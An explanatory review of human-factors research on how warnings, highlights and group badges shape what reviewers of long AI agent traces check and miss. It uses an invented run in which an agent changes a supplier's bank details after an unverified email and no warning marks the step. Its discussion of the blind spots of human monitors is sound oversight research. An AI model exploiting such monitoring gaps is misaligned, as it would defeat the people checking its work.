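# How highlights and warnings on some steps affect what reviewers of long AI agent runs inspect and miss

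## What a mark tells a reviewer, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages and editing records. A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final answer. A *step* is one action in the run, such as a call to another program (a tool call), together with the agent's stated reason for it and the result. The *trace* is the record of the run that a reviewer sees. Reviewers read traces to check whether the agent did what its users wanted and, if it didn't, to find where it went wrong.

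Because long traces are slow to read, many review tools use a *multi-level display*, which gathers steps into groups and shows only each group's title until the reviewer opens it. Many also put *marks* on some steps. A mark is anything that sets an item apart from its neighbors, such as a highlight, a warning triangle, or a check mark. Experimenters mostly call this a "cue". A *group badge* is a mark on a closed group that gives information about the steps inside, such as "3 warnings".

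Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and displays, have measured the effects of marks such as highlights and warnings since the 1980s. People find marked items faster, but the marks can also draw attention away from unmarked items. How strongly they do this depends on how often the marks are right and in what way they are wrong.

### An invented run of 120 steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to work through a month of supplier emails, update the supplier database and prepare the payments. The run takes 120 steps, which the review tool shows as six collapsed groups of 20. At step 87, in the fifth group, the agent replaces a supplier's bank account number because an email asked for the change. It never checks that the email came from the supplier, and the next payment will go to a stranger. On the screen, the step looks like forty others, because the stated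 reason is "supplier has sent new bank details" and the result is "record updated".

Nine other steps contain harmless faults, such as a mistyped search or a date that the agent misreads and then corrects. An automatic checker, a second program that grades each step, has put warnings on ten steps. Seven warnings are on faulty steps and three are on sound ones, but step 87 has no warning. All ten are in the second, third and sixth groups, which have badges showing how many warnings each contains. The other three groups have no badge.

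It is easy to see why anyone would want the warnings. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, set out the usual model of a search in which a person inspects items one by one until the target turns up:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of non-target items, T is the time to inspect and reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because the searcher finds the target halfway through, on average. A correct cue cuts the total to a + T. If a step takes half a minute to read, a reviewer looking for one fault among 120 steps needs about 30 minutes on average without a mark and about half a minute with a correct one, plus the time to confirm the fault in both cases.

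Two assumptions in that calculation fail for a real reviewer. The searcher in the model knows that there is a target, but the reviewer of a run doesn't, and so has to read all 120 steps, which takes a full hour, before calling the run clean. The cue in the model is also right, whereas a mark on a real run can be wrong.

### Four outcomes, and what one figure hides

A warning on a faulty step is a *hit*, and a faulty step without one is a *miss*. A warning on a sound step is a *false alarm*, and a sound step without one goes unnoticed. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty steps that carry a warning, 7 of 10 in the example. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound steps that carry one, 3 of 110, or 2.7%. The share of warnings that are right also happens to be 7 of 10 here, but it is calculated from the 10 marked steps rather than the 10 faulty ones.

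People often boil all this down to a single "reliability". The checker in the example judged 114 of the 120 steps correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Two very different checkers could claim the same figure on the same run:

| Checker | Correct on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of marks that are right | Faulty steps among the unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 114 of 120 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 110 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 116 |
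| The one in the example | 114 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 110 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 110 |
| Loud | 114 of 120 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 110 | 10 of 16 | 0 of 104 |

The quiet checker raises no false alarms but misses more than half of the faults. The loud one catches every fault but also leads the reviewer to inspect six sound steps unnecessarily. A checker that marked nothing would still be correct on the 110 of 120 steps that are sound, or 92%. So when an experiment describes a cue as "85% reliable", the figure means little unless the reader knows what the 85% is a percentage of.

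These figures also don't reflect how serious each fault is. In a hit rate of 70%, the changed bank account and the mistyped search each count as one fault.

The share of marks that are right also shifts with *prevalence*, the share of cases in which there is something to find, even if the checker itself stays exactly the same. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of steps that are faulty. Then

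share of marks that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

For the loud checker on the example run, this gives 10 in 16, or 63%. Suppose the same checker, with the same two rates, grades a cleaner run in which step 87 is the only fault. Then p is 1 in 120, and the checker should put six or seven warnings on sound steps for the one on step 87. The share of warnings that are right drops to 13%, so the checker would look worse to a reviewer of that run.

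False alarms add up when steps are grouped under one badge. If the loud checker's errors are independent, a group of 20 sound steps has about a two in three chance of containing at least one warning. A badge that only reported "contains a warning" would therefore appear on most groups of this size in most runs.

### Compliance and reliance

A reviewer responds both to warnings and to their absence. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* draws on analyses from 2001 and 2004 by the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer, who named these responses *compliance* and *reliance*. Compliance is acting on a warning. Reliance is assuming that all is well, and taking no precautions, when there is no warning. In the example, opening the ten marked steps is compliance, and leaving the three groups without badges closed is reliance.

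A reviewer who knew the checker's record would decide how readily to comply with marks based on the share of marks that are right. They would decide how far to rely on the absence of a mark based on the share of unmarked steps that are sound, which in the example is 107 of 110, or 97%. But 92% of all steps are sound, so an unmarked step is only five or six points more likely to be sound than an average step. Whether that is enough to justify skipping unmarked steps depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. It plainly is for a mistyped search, but it probably isn't for a payment to a stranger.

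The two responses are hard to tune separately. Most checkers produce a score and raise a warning when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, while raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Warden and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on imperfect automation, note that people trust an aid less as its reliability falls and are more sensitive to its false alarms than to its misses.

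One plausible reason is that reviewers discover a false alarm as soon as they read the marked step, but discover a miss only if they read a step with no warning, which relying on warnings makes them less likely to do. Someone who opens only marked steps could review a hundred runs and learn a lot about the checker's false alarms but nothing about its misses.

### Three routes to the same miss

Suppose the reviewer approves the run after missing a fault at step 87, which had no warning. The reviewer may have looked elsewhere, taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the step was fine, or stopped too soon.

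The simplest way a mark can mislead reviewers is by drawing their attention elsewhere. Here, the reviewer opens the second, third and sixth groups because they have badges, and leaves the fifth closed. Researchers who study medical images call this kind of failure a search error, which *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* defines as a case in which the eyes never land on the critical region. Search errors are common even without marks. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography come from radiologists not searching the area that held the lesion. Marks can make the problem worse. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, though less so when the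 cues were only partly reliable.

A multi-level display probably adds to the problem, since reviewers can't notice a closed step in passing. It can also make a false alarm useful. A mistaken warning on step 85 would have put a badge on the fifth group and brought the reviewer within two lines of the bank account.

On the inference route, the reviewer opens the fifth group and reads step 87. The reviewer sees new bank details, an updated record and no warning, assumes the checker looked into it, and moves on. The missing warning has replaced a judgment the reviewer would otherwise have made, perhaps by opening the email. Eye-tracking studies of unaided search show that how often people look straight at a target and still miss it varies a lot with the task. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports a study of chest X-rays in which very few of the errors came from never looking at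 the abnormality. In 35% the reader had looked at it only briefly, and in 58% the reader had looked for some time and dismissed it. The same review reports that in a laboratory search for faint letter T's among L's, never looking at the target was the largest category of error, at 37.8%. These results differ too much to predict which route is most common in agent traces, where each item is a paragraph to read and understand.

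In the stopping route, the reviewer means to go through all six groups but begins with the ten warnings, writes up the seven real faults, and stops because the job feels finished. Radiologists have suspected a similar effect since the 1960s, called "satisfaction of search", in which a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another in the same image. The effect is well established, but it is much less certain that stopping early causes it. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence for early stopping and finds it mixed. Radiologists in an early test spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one, and people in a later eye-tracking experiment kept looking after their first find. However, people who searched for less time after a first find missed more second targets, and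 people who expected a second target searched for longer.

That last result matters most here because a badge reading "3 warnings" looks much like a count of everything there is to find. If it makes a reviewer less likely to expect a fourth, the reviewer would probably stop searching sooner. This is a conjecture, since the studies behind it did not include badges.

Reviewers can also stop early without feeling satisfied with what they've found. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* describes a computational model of visual search in which one strategy answers "absent" after a set number of eye movements, missing any target it hasn't reached by then. A reviewer with half an hour per run is in a similar position, because at half a minute a step, the three groups with badges take up all of that time. Making targets rarer has a similar effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and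 improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that detection fell from about 93% to 70% when experimenters cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

Adamo and colleagues also discuss explanations that apply across these routes. One is that finding a first target primes the searcher to look for more of the same kind. A reviewer who has just confirmed several failed tool calls may keep looking for failed tool calls and so miss step 87, which succeeded.

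A log of the reviewer's clicks would not distinguish attention from stopping, since the fifth group stays closed in both. Requiring the reviewer to open every group before approving a run would address both problems. It would not address inference, and might make it more common, because a tired reviewer would go past 60 more blanks.

### Attentional tunneling and automation bias

*Attentional tunneling* is a term from human-factors research in aviation. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) defines it as keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation of a problem or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal". How long is too long depends on the expected loss from ignoring other sources, explanations and tasks. Wickens and Alexander (2009) treat tunneling as a problem of managing and prioritizing tasks. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing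 Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes the 2005 definition and gives the Eastern Airlines 401 accident of 1972 as an example. The crew were absorbed in a landing-gear problem and ignored audible warnings about their descent.

Under this definition, spending a long time on one warning is tunneling only if the unread groups could contain a serious problem. For example, a reviewer who spends 25 of 30 minutes on one warning in the third group is just being thorough if the unread groups couldn't contain such a problem.

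*Automation bias* is following an automatic aid without adequately checking the evidence it rests on. A reviewer shows it by copying a warning into the report without reading the step, or by passing step 87 because it has no warning. The tunneling reviewer may show no automation bias, because they carefully checked every email behind that one warning. According to Warden and colleagues, the bias can be worse with better aids, because people are more inclined to follow an aid that is nearly always right, but they also cite work that disagrees.

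Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" more narrowly, for the response to wrong advice, and call the response to missing advice "complacency". By their definitions, accepting a false alarm would be automation bias, and letting step 87 through would be complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations where other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who reviews agent runs between other duties fits that description better than someone who does nothing else.

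## Highlighted items in lists and tables: when highlighting slows the search

In some of the first tests of highlighting on computer screens, it slowed the search, although under the search-time formula above a correct mark can only save time. In 1985, Gomberg asked people to find a target digit among four other digits. In some conditions one of the five was boxed, blinking or in reverse video (text and background colors swapped), and in another all five were plain. All three kinds of highlighting made the search significantly slower, according to Hicks's *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information* (2007).

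Fisher and Tan (1987), in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays*, warned that enthusiasm for highlighting "might be misplaced", at least for displays with few options, and set out to test highlighting on displays with many more. They returned to small displays in *Visual Displays: The Highlighting Paradox* (1989). Gomberg hadn't tested color, which is usually the most effective kind of highlighting. Fisher and Tan also wondered how much *highlighting validity* mattered, meaning the share of searches in which the item sought is highlighted.

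Their first experiment compared color, reverse video and blinking with plain displays, at 50% validity. Hicks reports that people searched faster with color than with reverse video or blinking, but no faster than with plain displays. Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, summarizes the overall result by saying that highlighting never made people faster and sometimes made them slower.

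In the second experiment, the same people did the same task with highlights that were always correct (100% validity). Fisher and Tan reasoned that if people had always looked at the highlighted digit first, they would have responded to a correct highlight equally fast in both experiments. They were faster at 100% validity. Practice may explain some of the gain, but people seem to have often not followed the highlight in the first experiment, when it was right only half the time.

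The next issue of the same journal carried a result much more favorable to highlighting. Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989), in *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, were interested in office workers searching long lists of options. They varied how many options they highlighted, whether these were blocked or random, and how likely the target was to be among them (the validity). Conejo describes the task as a search for one word among others, at 75% or 25% validity. People were slower at 25% than at 75%, but faster at both than with no highlighting.

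Highlighting helped people find a word in a list even when it was right only a quarter of the time, but it didn't help them find a digit among five when it was right half the time. According to Conejo, Fisher and Tan explain that a complex display takes so long to search unaided that even an unreliable highlight is worth following. With five digits, people lose little time by ignoring the highlight.

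### Counting inspections

A simplified model shows how far that explanation goes. Suppose a display has n items, including exactly one target, and h of them are highlighted. The target is among the highlighted items with probability v, the validity. Inspecting an item takes T seconds. (The letters n, h and p have different meanings here than in the formulas above.)

The first case is a searcher who always inspects the highlighted items before the rest, in random order within each set. If the target is highlighted, the searcher needs (h + 1)/2 inspections on average. If it isn't, the searcher inspects all h highlighted items without finding the target, then needs another (n − h + 1)/2 inspections on average. Weighting these two totals by v and 1 − v gives an average of (n + h + 1 − vn)/2. Without highlighting the average is (n + 1)/2, so highlighting saves (vn − h)/2 inspections.

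A searcher who starts with the unhighlighted items instead loses exactly as much as the first searcher gains. If p is the probability of starting with the highlighted items, the two cases combine into

average saving = T(2p − 1)(vn − h)/2

If a searcher starts with the highlighted items more than half the time, highlighting saves time only if v is greater than h/n, meaning that the highlighted set contains the target more often than a random set of the same size would. The table shows some cases for a searcher who always starts with the highlighted items (p = 1).

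| Display | Inspections if the highlight is right | If it is wrong | Average at 50% validity | No highlighting | Break-even validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 digits, 1 highlighted | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 20% |
| 20 options, 5 highlighted | 3 | 13 | 8 | 10.5 | 25% |
| 120 steps, 10 marked | 5.5 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 60.5 | 8% |

Conejo concludes from the early experiments that validity should be at least 50% for highlighting to help. The model has no such fixed threshold, and the word-list result at 25% validity also counts against one. Whether highlighting helps depends on how its validity compares with the share of items highlighted.

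Fisher, Coury and colleagues wanted to work out which options to highlight to make the average search as short as possible. The simplified model also gives a rule for this. Highlighting one more option adds 1 to h and adds n times that option's share of searches to vn, so it shortens the average search only if users look for that option in more than 1/n of their searches, or 5% in a menu of 20. If five commands in that menu each account for 10% of searches, highlighting those five saves an average of 2.5 inspections per search. Highlighting a sixth that accounts for only 3% of searches reduces the saving to 2.3.

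Fisher, Coury and colleagues' own model involves more rereading. As Conejo describes it, people search the highlighted options, then the entire display, and if they still haven't found the target, they check the highlighted options again before answering that it is absent. If the search of the entire display includes the highlighted options, a wrong highlight in the 20-option case leads to 15.5 inspections rather than 13. The average rises from 8 to 9.25, still below the 10.5 needed without highlighting, and the break-even validity rises from 25% to 40%.

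Their model also covers displays with no target, which the simplified one leaves out. Someone searching 20 plain options inspects all 20 before answering "absent". With five of them highlighted, the count rises to 25 or 30, depending on whether the middle pass includes the highlighted options. Highlighting can only add work to these searches, and a reviewer reading a run with no faults is doing this kind of search.

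### What it takes for highlighting to slow people down

The table makes the results of the five-digit experiments more surprising. At 50% validity, following the highlight should have saved an average of three-quarters of an inspection. Tamborello and Byrne later ran a version of the task and, in *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, estimate that a trial takes about 300 milliseconds when the first digit inspected is the target and about 900 when all five are searched. Each additional digit therefore takes roughly 150 milliseconds, so the expected saving that did not appear was about 110 milliseconds.

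Highlighting must also have added some time, c, to the search. It slows people down when c is greater than the saving, T(2p − 1)(vn − h)/2. That means more than 110 milliseconds for someone who always starts with the highlighted digit (p = 1), and more than about 55 for someone who does so three times in four (p = 0.75). At p = 0.5 there is no saving, so any added time makes the highlighted display slower. The second experiment suggests that p was below 1, so the added time may have been small.

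The formula could also give a loss without any added delay, but only if p were below one half. That would mean people avoided the highlighted digit more often than they sought it out, which seems unlikely because it was four times as likely to be the target as any other digit.

When highlighting slows the search, the reason probably depends on the kind of highlighting. Conejo points out that people can identify a blinking item only while it is switched on. Reverse video may make a character harder to read, and people may also hesitate over whether to trust the highlight. Philipsen, in *Half valid colour highlighting and visual search in menu options*, notes that half-valid highlighting made Fisher and Tan's participants search worse with some kinds of highlighting but not with color, which would fit the explanation that some highlighting makes items harder to read.

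Other comparisons mostly favor color but disagree about other kinds of highlighting. In *Improving searching and reading performance*, highlighting made people better at searching tables, and color worked best, followed by reverse video and then blinking. *Highlighting in Alphanumeric Displays* (1989) reports that on one-color screens, searches were faster with reverse video than with extra brightness. *Highlighting with Flicker Some Basic Visual Search Considerations* (Van Orden and DiVita, 1993) cites earlier research in which flicker shortened searches for highlighted symbols and did not distract people who were looking for unhighlighted ones.

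Some of the disagreement comes from how experimenters defined the benefit of highlighting. In *Effects of six different highlighting modes on visual search performance*, 62 people looked for a given command in a list of menu options, some of which were highlighted. The paper defines the benefit as the difference in search time between searches in which the target was highlighted and searches in which it wasn't. On that measure, red did very well and bright white gave no benefit. But people found their targets fastest with bright white, and red was only middling in speed.

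In the simplified model, the gap in search time between a wrong highlight and a right one is T(2p − 1)n/2. This doesn't depend on the validity v, so the gap measures how strongly people follow the highlight, and it can be large even when people would search the display faster without highlighting. To find out whether highlighting saves time, a designer has to compare the highlighted display with an unhighlighted one.

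### Space Shuttle displays and web pages

Most of these experiments used small, artificial displays. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991), in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, used two real ones from the Space Shuttle, Orbit Maneuver Execute and Relative Navigation. Each appeared in its current, poorly formatted version and in a version the researchers had reformatted according to design principles. Every participant searched both versions with valid highlighting, invalid highlighting and none. Conejo adds that participants answered questions about the values of displayed items, and that 80% of the displays had highlighting, half of it valid.

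On the current displays, valid highlighting made people faster and invalid highlighting didn't measurably slow them down. The simplified model predicts this difference, because a valid highlight saves (n − h)/2 inspections and an invalid one adds only h/2. When a crowded screen has just a few highlighted items, the saving is large and the added time is hard to detect amid the ordinary variation in search times.

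On the redesigned displays, highlighting had no reliable effect either way. The model also provides a possible explanation for this, which the experiment didn't test. People can go straight to the right area of a well-organized display, so they have few items to inspect and a highlight can't save them much searching. This is a reason for designers of review tools to improve the grouping and titles of steps before adding highlights.

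Hicks found a similar pattern on web pages about prescription drugs. People searched for keywords about a drug's risks in two tasks, and knew the keyword was on the page in only one of them. Valid highlighting made them faster and more accurate in both tasks. Invalid highlighting did not significantly change speed or accuracy compared with no highlighting. People were also slower and less accurate when the keyword was at the bottom of the page.

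Items in a trace also have wording, unlike digits in a row. Tamborello and Byrne tested whether highlighting interacts with wording that tells people how useful a link is likely to be. The two effects were almost perfectly additive, so neither could make up for the other being poor. Step 87 in the invented run is unmarked and described only as "record updated", so it has neither advantage.

### Do searchers adjust to how often the highlight is right?

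In the model, p is fixed, but people can presumably learn how far to trust a highlight. *Adaptive but non-optimal visual search behavior with highlighted displays* (Tamborello and Byrne, 2007) tested this with the five-digit task. People saw a row of five digits, found the one below 5 and pressed the matching key. On half of the trials, one digit was red. The red digit was the target on between 0% and 100% of those trials, with a different percentage for each group.

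The group with 100% validity took 602 milliseconds on average when there was a red digit. In *Fast Learning*, Tamborello and Byrne compare this with ACT-R, a computer model of human thought and action, which predicts about 300 milliseconds for someone who looks at the red digit first. If the best case is 300 and the worst is 900, an average of 600 would mean that people looked at the red digit first only about half the time, even though it was always the target. Tamborello and Byrne ask whether people were avoiding it that often or doing something else that their models didn't capture. People may also just need longer to read a digit and press a key than ACT-R assumes.

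Their follow-up experiment changed the validity partway through without telling the 109 students who took part. Each student did six blocks of 60 trials. Validity moved between 16% and 84% for some groups and between 34% and 68% for others, at the start of either the third or the fifth block.

People adjusted quickly. When validity fell from 84% to 16%, the gap in search time between wrong and right highlights shrank by about 200 milliseconds. In the simplified model, that corresponds to a drop of about 0.27 in the probability of looking at the red digit first. Whether people had spent two or four blocks at the old level made no reliable difference. The gap changed by 83 milliseconds a block after a fall in validity and by 57 after a rise, but this difference was not statistically reliable, so the experiment did not settle whether people lose trust faster than they gain it.

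With one red digit in five, the break-even validity is 20%, so at 16% the best strategy is to look at the red digit last. Tamborello and Byrne suggest that someone who skips an unlikely red digit stands to gain about 200 milliseconds over someone who ignores color. The gain is much smaller in the simplified model, where leaving the red digit until last saves only half an inspection on average, or about 75 milliseconds, even if it is never the target. At 16%, it saves about 15 milliseconds, which few people would notice.

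Highlighting that is unrelated to the target may have no effect. Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003), in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, had eight students look for one aircraft among nine on a cockpit traffic display. On some trials about half of the aircraft were bright, and the target was as likely to be dim as bright. The students did not find bright targets sooner than dim ones, which suggests that they didn't tend to check the bright aircraft first. However, the sample was small and the study tested only brightness.

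People who are told how to search may not keep following the instructions. *Explicit strategy instructions boost visual search optimality, but the benefits are short-lived* compared two groups of 60 people on a related search task. The instructed group searched better, but its advantage faded over time, perhaps because the best strategy takes more effort.

The five-digit task is nearly ideal for learning how far to trust the highlighting. Each trial lasts less than a second and ends when the person finds the target, so people learn every time whether the highlight was right. Reviewers of agent runs rarely get that feedback on unmarked steps, so we shouldn't expect them to adjust to a checker as quickly as these students adjusted to a red digit.

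### One target, and a search that always finds it

The simplified model favors highlighting because it assumes that there is exactly one target and that people keep looking until they find it. If a reviewer knows that one payment in the invented run went to a stranger, and reads steps until they find out why, ten marks on other steps will add five inspections on average. At half a minute each, those inspections add two and a half minutes to a search of about 30 minutes.

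Under the same assumption, a checker can look excellent even if most of its warnings are wrong. When step 87 is the only fault, 13% of the loud checker's warnings are right. But its highlighting validity is 100% because the faulty step is always among the marked ones, so the average search falls from about 60 steps to about four.

An ordinary reviewer, who doesn't know whether there is a fault, may read the marked steps, see nothing serious and approve the run. Wrong marks can therefore make the reviewer miss the fault entirely, rather than just read five more steps before finding it. The model measures only the delay and can't count misses.

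Hicks's second task comes closer to this situation because the keyword might not be on the page. Wrong highlighting still didn't make people less accurate, but they knew exactly which word they were looking for. In Conejo's own experiment, participants used an electronic map to find a target in a simulated view from an aircraft. The highlight on the map was right 60% of the time, and when it was wrong, the real target was sometimes missing from the view. Correct highlighting gave no significant benefit, and wrong highlighting made people perform worse. Conejo advised against highlighting targets unless the highlighting could be guaranteed to be accurate.

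## Soldiers and searchers guided to marked targets

A highlight can do harm even when it is always accurate. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested cues that were never wrong. People missed more of the most important targets when a cue pointed at something else nearby.

### Tanks, soldiers and a nuclear device

Sixteen people, eight of them military, played scouts in unfamiliar territory. Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which superimposes symbols on the wearer's view. On each trial, they searched three walls for a camouflaged object and pressed a button when they found it. They then classified it as friend or foe if it was a tank or a soldier, and gave its compass bearing. While searching, they also had to press another button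 whenever a growing bar on the display passed a marker.

Each block of 20 trials included six tanks, six soldiers and six land mines, one per trial. Every tank had an arrow pointing toward it, which changed into a lock-on symbol once the tank was in view. Half of the mines also had arrows, but the soldiers never did. On the other two trials, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had an arrow, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets, and the instructions gave it priority over them.

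Mines appeared both with and without arrows. People found them much faster with an arrow, but about equally often either way. They found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. But they found the nuclear device on only 72% of trials when it was near a soldier, and on 53% when it was near a tank and its arrow.

The arrow led people to the right part of the terrain, and when they noticed a device near a tank, they did so sooner than for one near a soldier. But people in this experiment failed to report a high-contrast nuclear device almost half the time after arriving within 15 degrees of it. This weakens the case that false alarms, such as a mistaken warning on step 85, can be useful.

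The result is harder to interpret because people could report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank lost the chance to find the device. When the device was near a soldier, people had to find both unaided, and the device was easier to see. When it was near a tank, the arrow helped them find the tank. Some of the 19-point difference may therefore come from people finding the tank first and ending the trial, rather than from attention that stayed fixed on the tank. The instructions gave people a reason to look around before reporting a tank, but many evidently didn't. Of the three ways to miss step 87, ending the trial at the tank is most like stopping too soon.

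### A cue that is right three times in four

Yeh and Wickens then tested cues that could be wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned air vehicle and searched for targets camouflaged in terrain. Some targets had cues, which were either 100% or 75% reliable. According to Warden and colleagues, a wrong cue pointed at something that was not a target.

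The cues helped people find the targets they expected but caused tunneling, and both effects were smaller at 75% reliability.

Making cues slightly unreliable would get people to look around more, but they would also lose some of the help the cues are meant to provide.

The 1998 figures allow a rough estimate of how much search time cues save for each additional device missed. At the experiment's proportions, 100 of every 1,000 cued searches would involve a scene that also contained a nuclear device. Finding a target took between 5 and 15 seconds, so a cue might save up to 10 seconds per search, or 150 minutes over the other 900 searches. But cues also raised the miss rate for the devices from 28% to 47%, which would mean 19 more missed devices. The time saved would therefore be at most about eight minutes per additional missed device.

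Suppose the cue becomes less reliable and people follow it half as often. If the time saved and the additional misses both fall by half, people save 75 minutes and miss nine or ten more devices than they would without cues. They still save about eight minutes per additional missed device. In practice they would save less time per miss, because a wrong cue also wastes time by leading people to the wrong place.

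To cure tunneling, a change would have to reduce the extra misses without losing as much of the time saved. That would happen if people quickly widened their attention as the cue became less reliable but kept using it when it was right. Yeh and Wickens showed that the extra misses and the time saved both shrink as the cue becomes less reliable, so the trade-off could become somewhat better or somewhat worse. Either way, saving eight minutes does not justify missing a nuclear device.

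The 2001 experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. More realistic images made people rely more on reliable cues. However, in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, which appears to report the same experiment, Yeh and Wickens (2000) found no direct effect of realism on trust. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes, and people may have relied more on the cue for that reason.

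### Cues that point only roughly

A cue can be correct but vague, like a group badge that narrows the search to 20 steps without picking one out. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) varied how precisely a cue located its target and compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one. A helmet-mounted display saves people from looking down, but its symbols may make the scene behind them harder to see.

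When the display showed little else, people found cued targets better with the helmet-mounted display than with the handheld one, however imprecise the cue, but they were no better at finding uncued targets. When the helmet-mounted display also showed information irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well than with the handheld display, and the loss grew with the amount of information they had to inspect.

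*Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), an earlier conference paper apparently on the same experiments, reports slightly poorer detection when a cue was off by more than 7.5 degrees. People also trusted the cues less when they were less precise, and as a result spread their attention more widely on trials after the automation had unexpectedly failed. Imprecision seems to have had much the same effect as unreliability, in that people gave up some of the cues' help and looked around more.

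A badge on a group might therefore leave reviewers more alert to the other steps in that group than a warning on one step would. This is a guess, because people in the experiments looked around a landscape and could see everything near the target at once, whereas the steps in a group take time to read.

### An arrow, a map and a picture

In the experiments with the nuclear device, the cue led people to a real target, and they missed another one. Warden and colleagues studied what happens when the cue leads to the wrong object. Their 56 participants were psychology students wearing an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual images to the wearer's view of a real room. Forty-eight objects surrounded them on the floor, a table and a shelf. Each object was made of five colored toy blocks, and many looked alike.

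A student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it in the room. On some trials the student had no help. On others the headset showed a green arrow pointing to the object, a map of the room with the object highlighted, or the picture of the object, which stayed in view throughout the search.

The cue was always right for half of the students. For the other 28, it was wrong on two of every 12 trials (17%) with each kind of cue, and the instructions warned them that it might be unreliable. When the cue was wrong, the object in the picture wasn't in the room, and the arrow or map led to a similar object that differed in details such as color and shape. The correct response was then to select a plain blue object, which meant "not present".

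The table compares the arrow cue and the picture cue against no cue. The search times are for all the students, but the accuracy figures for the two cues are only for the 28 whose cues were sometimes wrong. The last column combines the two columns before it, with five right cues for every wrong one.

| Cue | Search time compared with no cue | Accuracy when the cue is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Average accuracy |
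|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | about 10 seconds faster | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture | about 5 seconds slower | 80% | 43% | 74% |
| None | | | | 65% |

(One sentence in the paper gives accuracy with a wrong picture cue as 57%, but its other figures fit 43%.) Students took two or three seconds longer with the map than with the arrow, and did about as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow.

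The arrow was most effective because it removed nearly all of the searching. Under the search-time formula, the student inspects one object instead of an average of 24. But the student then has only that object to judge, which looks almost right, and must compare it with a memory of the target. A student with the picture takes longer because they have to look through many objects, but they can compare each one directly with the image on the headset.

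Warden and colleagues argue that automation bias caused the low accuracy when the arrow was wrong, and that this bias is stronger when the cue is more compelling.

Some of the results, however, suggest that the students weren't simply obeying the cues. With every kind of cue, including the arrow, they took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, so at least some of them had doubts. Students whose arrow was always right still scored only 92%, so they sometimes rejected or overlooked the object it pointed to. Poor evidence for checking the cue may explain much of the gap between the arrow and the picture. Separating this explanation from obedience would take an experiment that combined the arrow with a permanent picture of the target.

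The difference matters for review tools because a reviewer who clicks on a warning and jumps to the marked step is in the same position as a student with the arrow. If the students trusted the arrow too much, the reviewer needs training or a less forceful warning. If they couldn't check it, it would be better to show the evidence next to the warning, such as the supplier's email beside the old and new bank details.

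Based on the averages in the table, the arrow is the best choice for someone who cares only about the number of correct answers. It beats the picture when it is right more than 77% of the time, and beats no cue when it is right more than 68% of the time, assuming that people respond to right and wrong cues as they did here. These thresholds are rough, because the results of Yeh and Wickens suggest that people would follow a less reliable arrow less readily. The averages also don't show that when the arrow was wrong, students who had it were wrong seven times in eight.

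There is good evidence that correct cues help searchers. A year earlier, Warden, Wickens and colleagues used a similar task in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, with 32 objects and cues that were always right. Searches took 10.2 seconds without a cue, 4.9 with the arrow, 6.7 with the map and 9.2 with the picture. Errors fell from 18.8% without a cue to 7.3% with the arrow.

### Later tests of tunneling

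The toy-block experiments had only one target per trial, so they couldn't show whether the arrow made people miss something else. In a Colorado State University dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) added a second target. In three experiments, people searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. One experiment used a wide desktop display, one an augmented-reality headset, and one a moving scene in virtual reality.

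Cues made the search more efficient in all three. People also followed wrong cues, and did so slightly more often when one cue gave the general direction and another marked the exact spot. But Warden found only a trend toward more misses of the uncued, high-priority target. Wickens co-advised the dissertation, and the task closely resembled the one with the nuclear device, so a poor copy of the original method is unlikely to explain the weak result.

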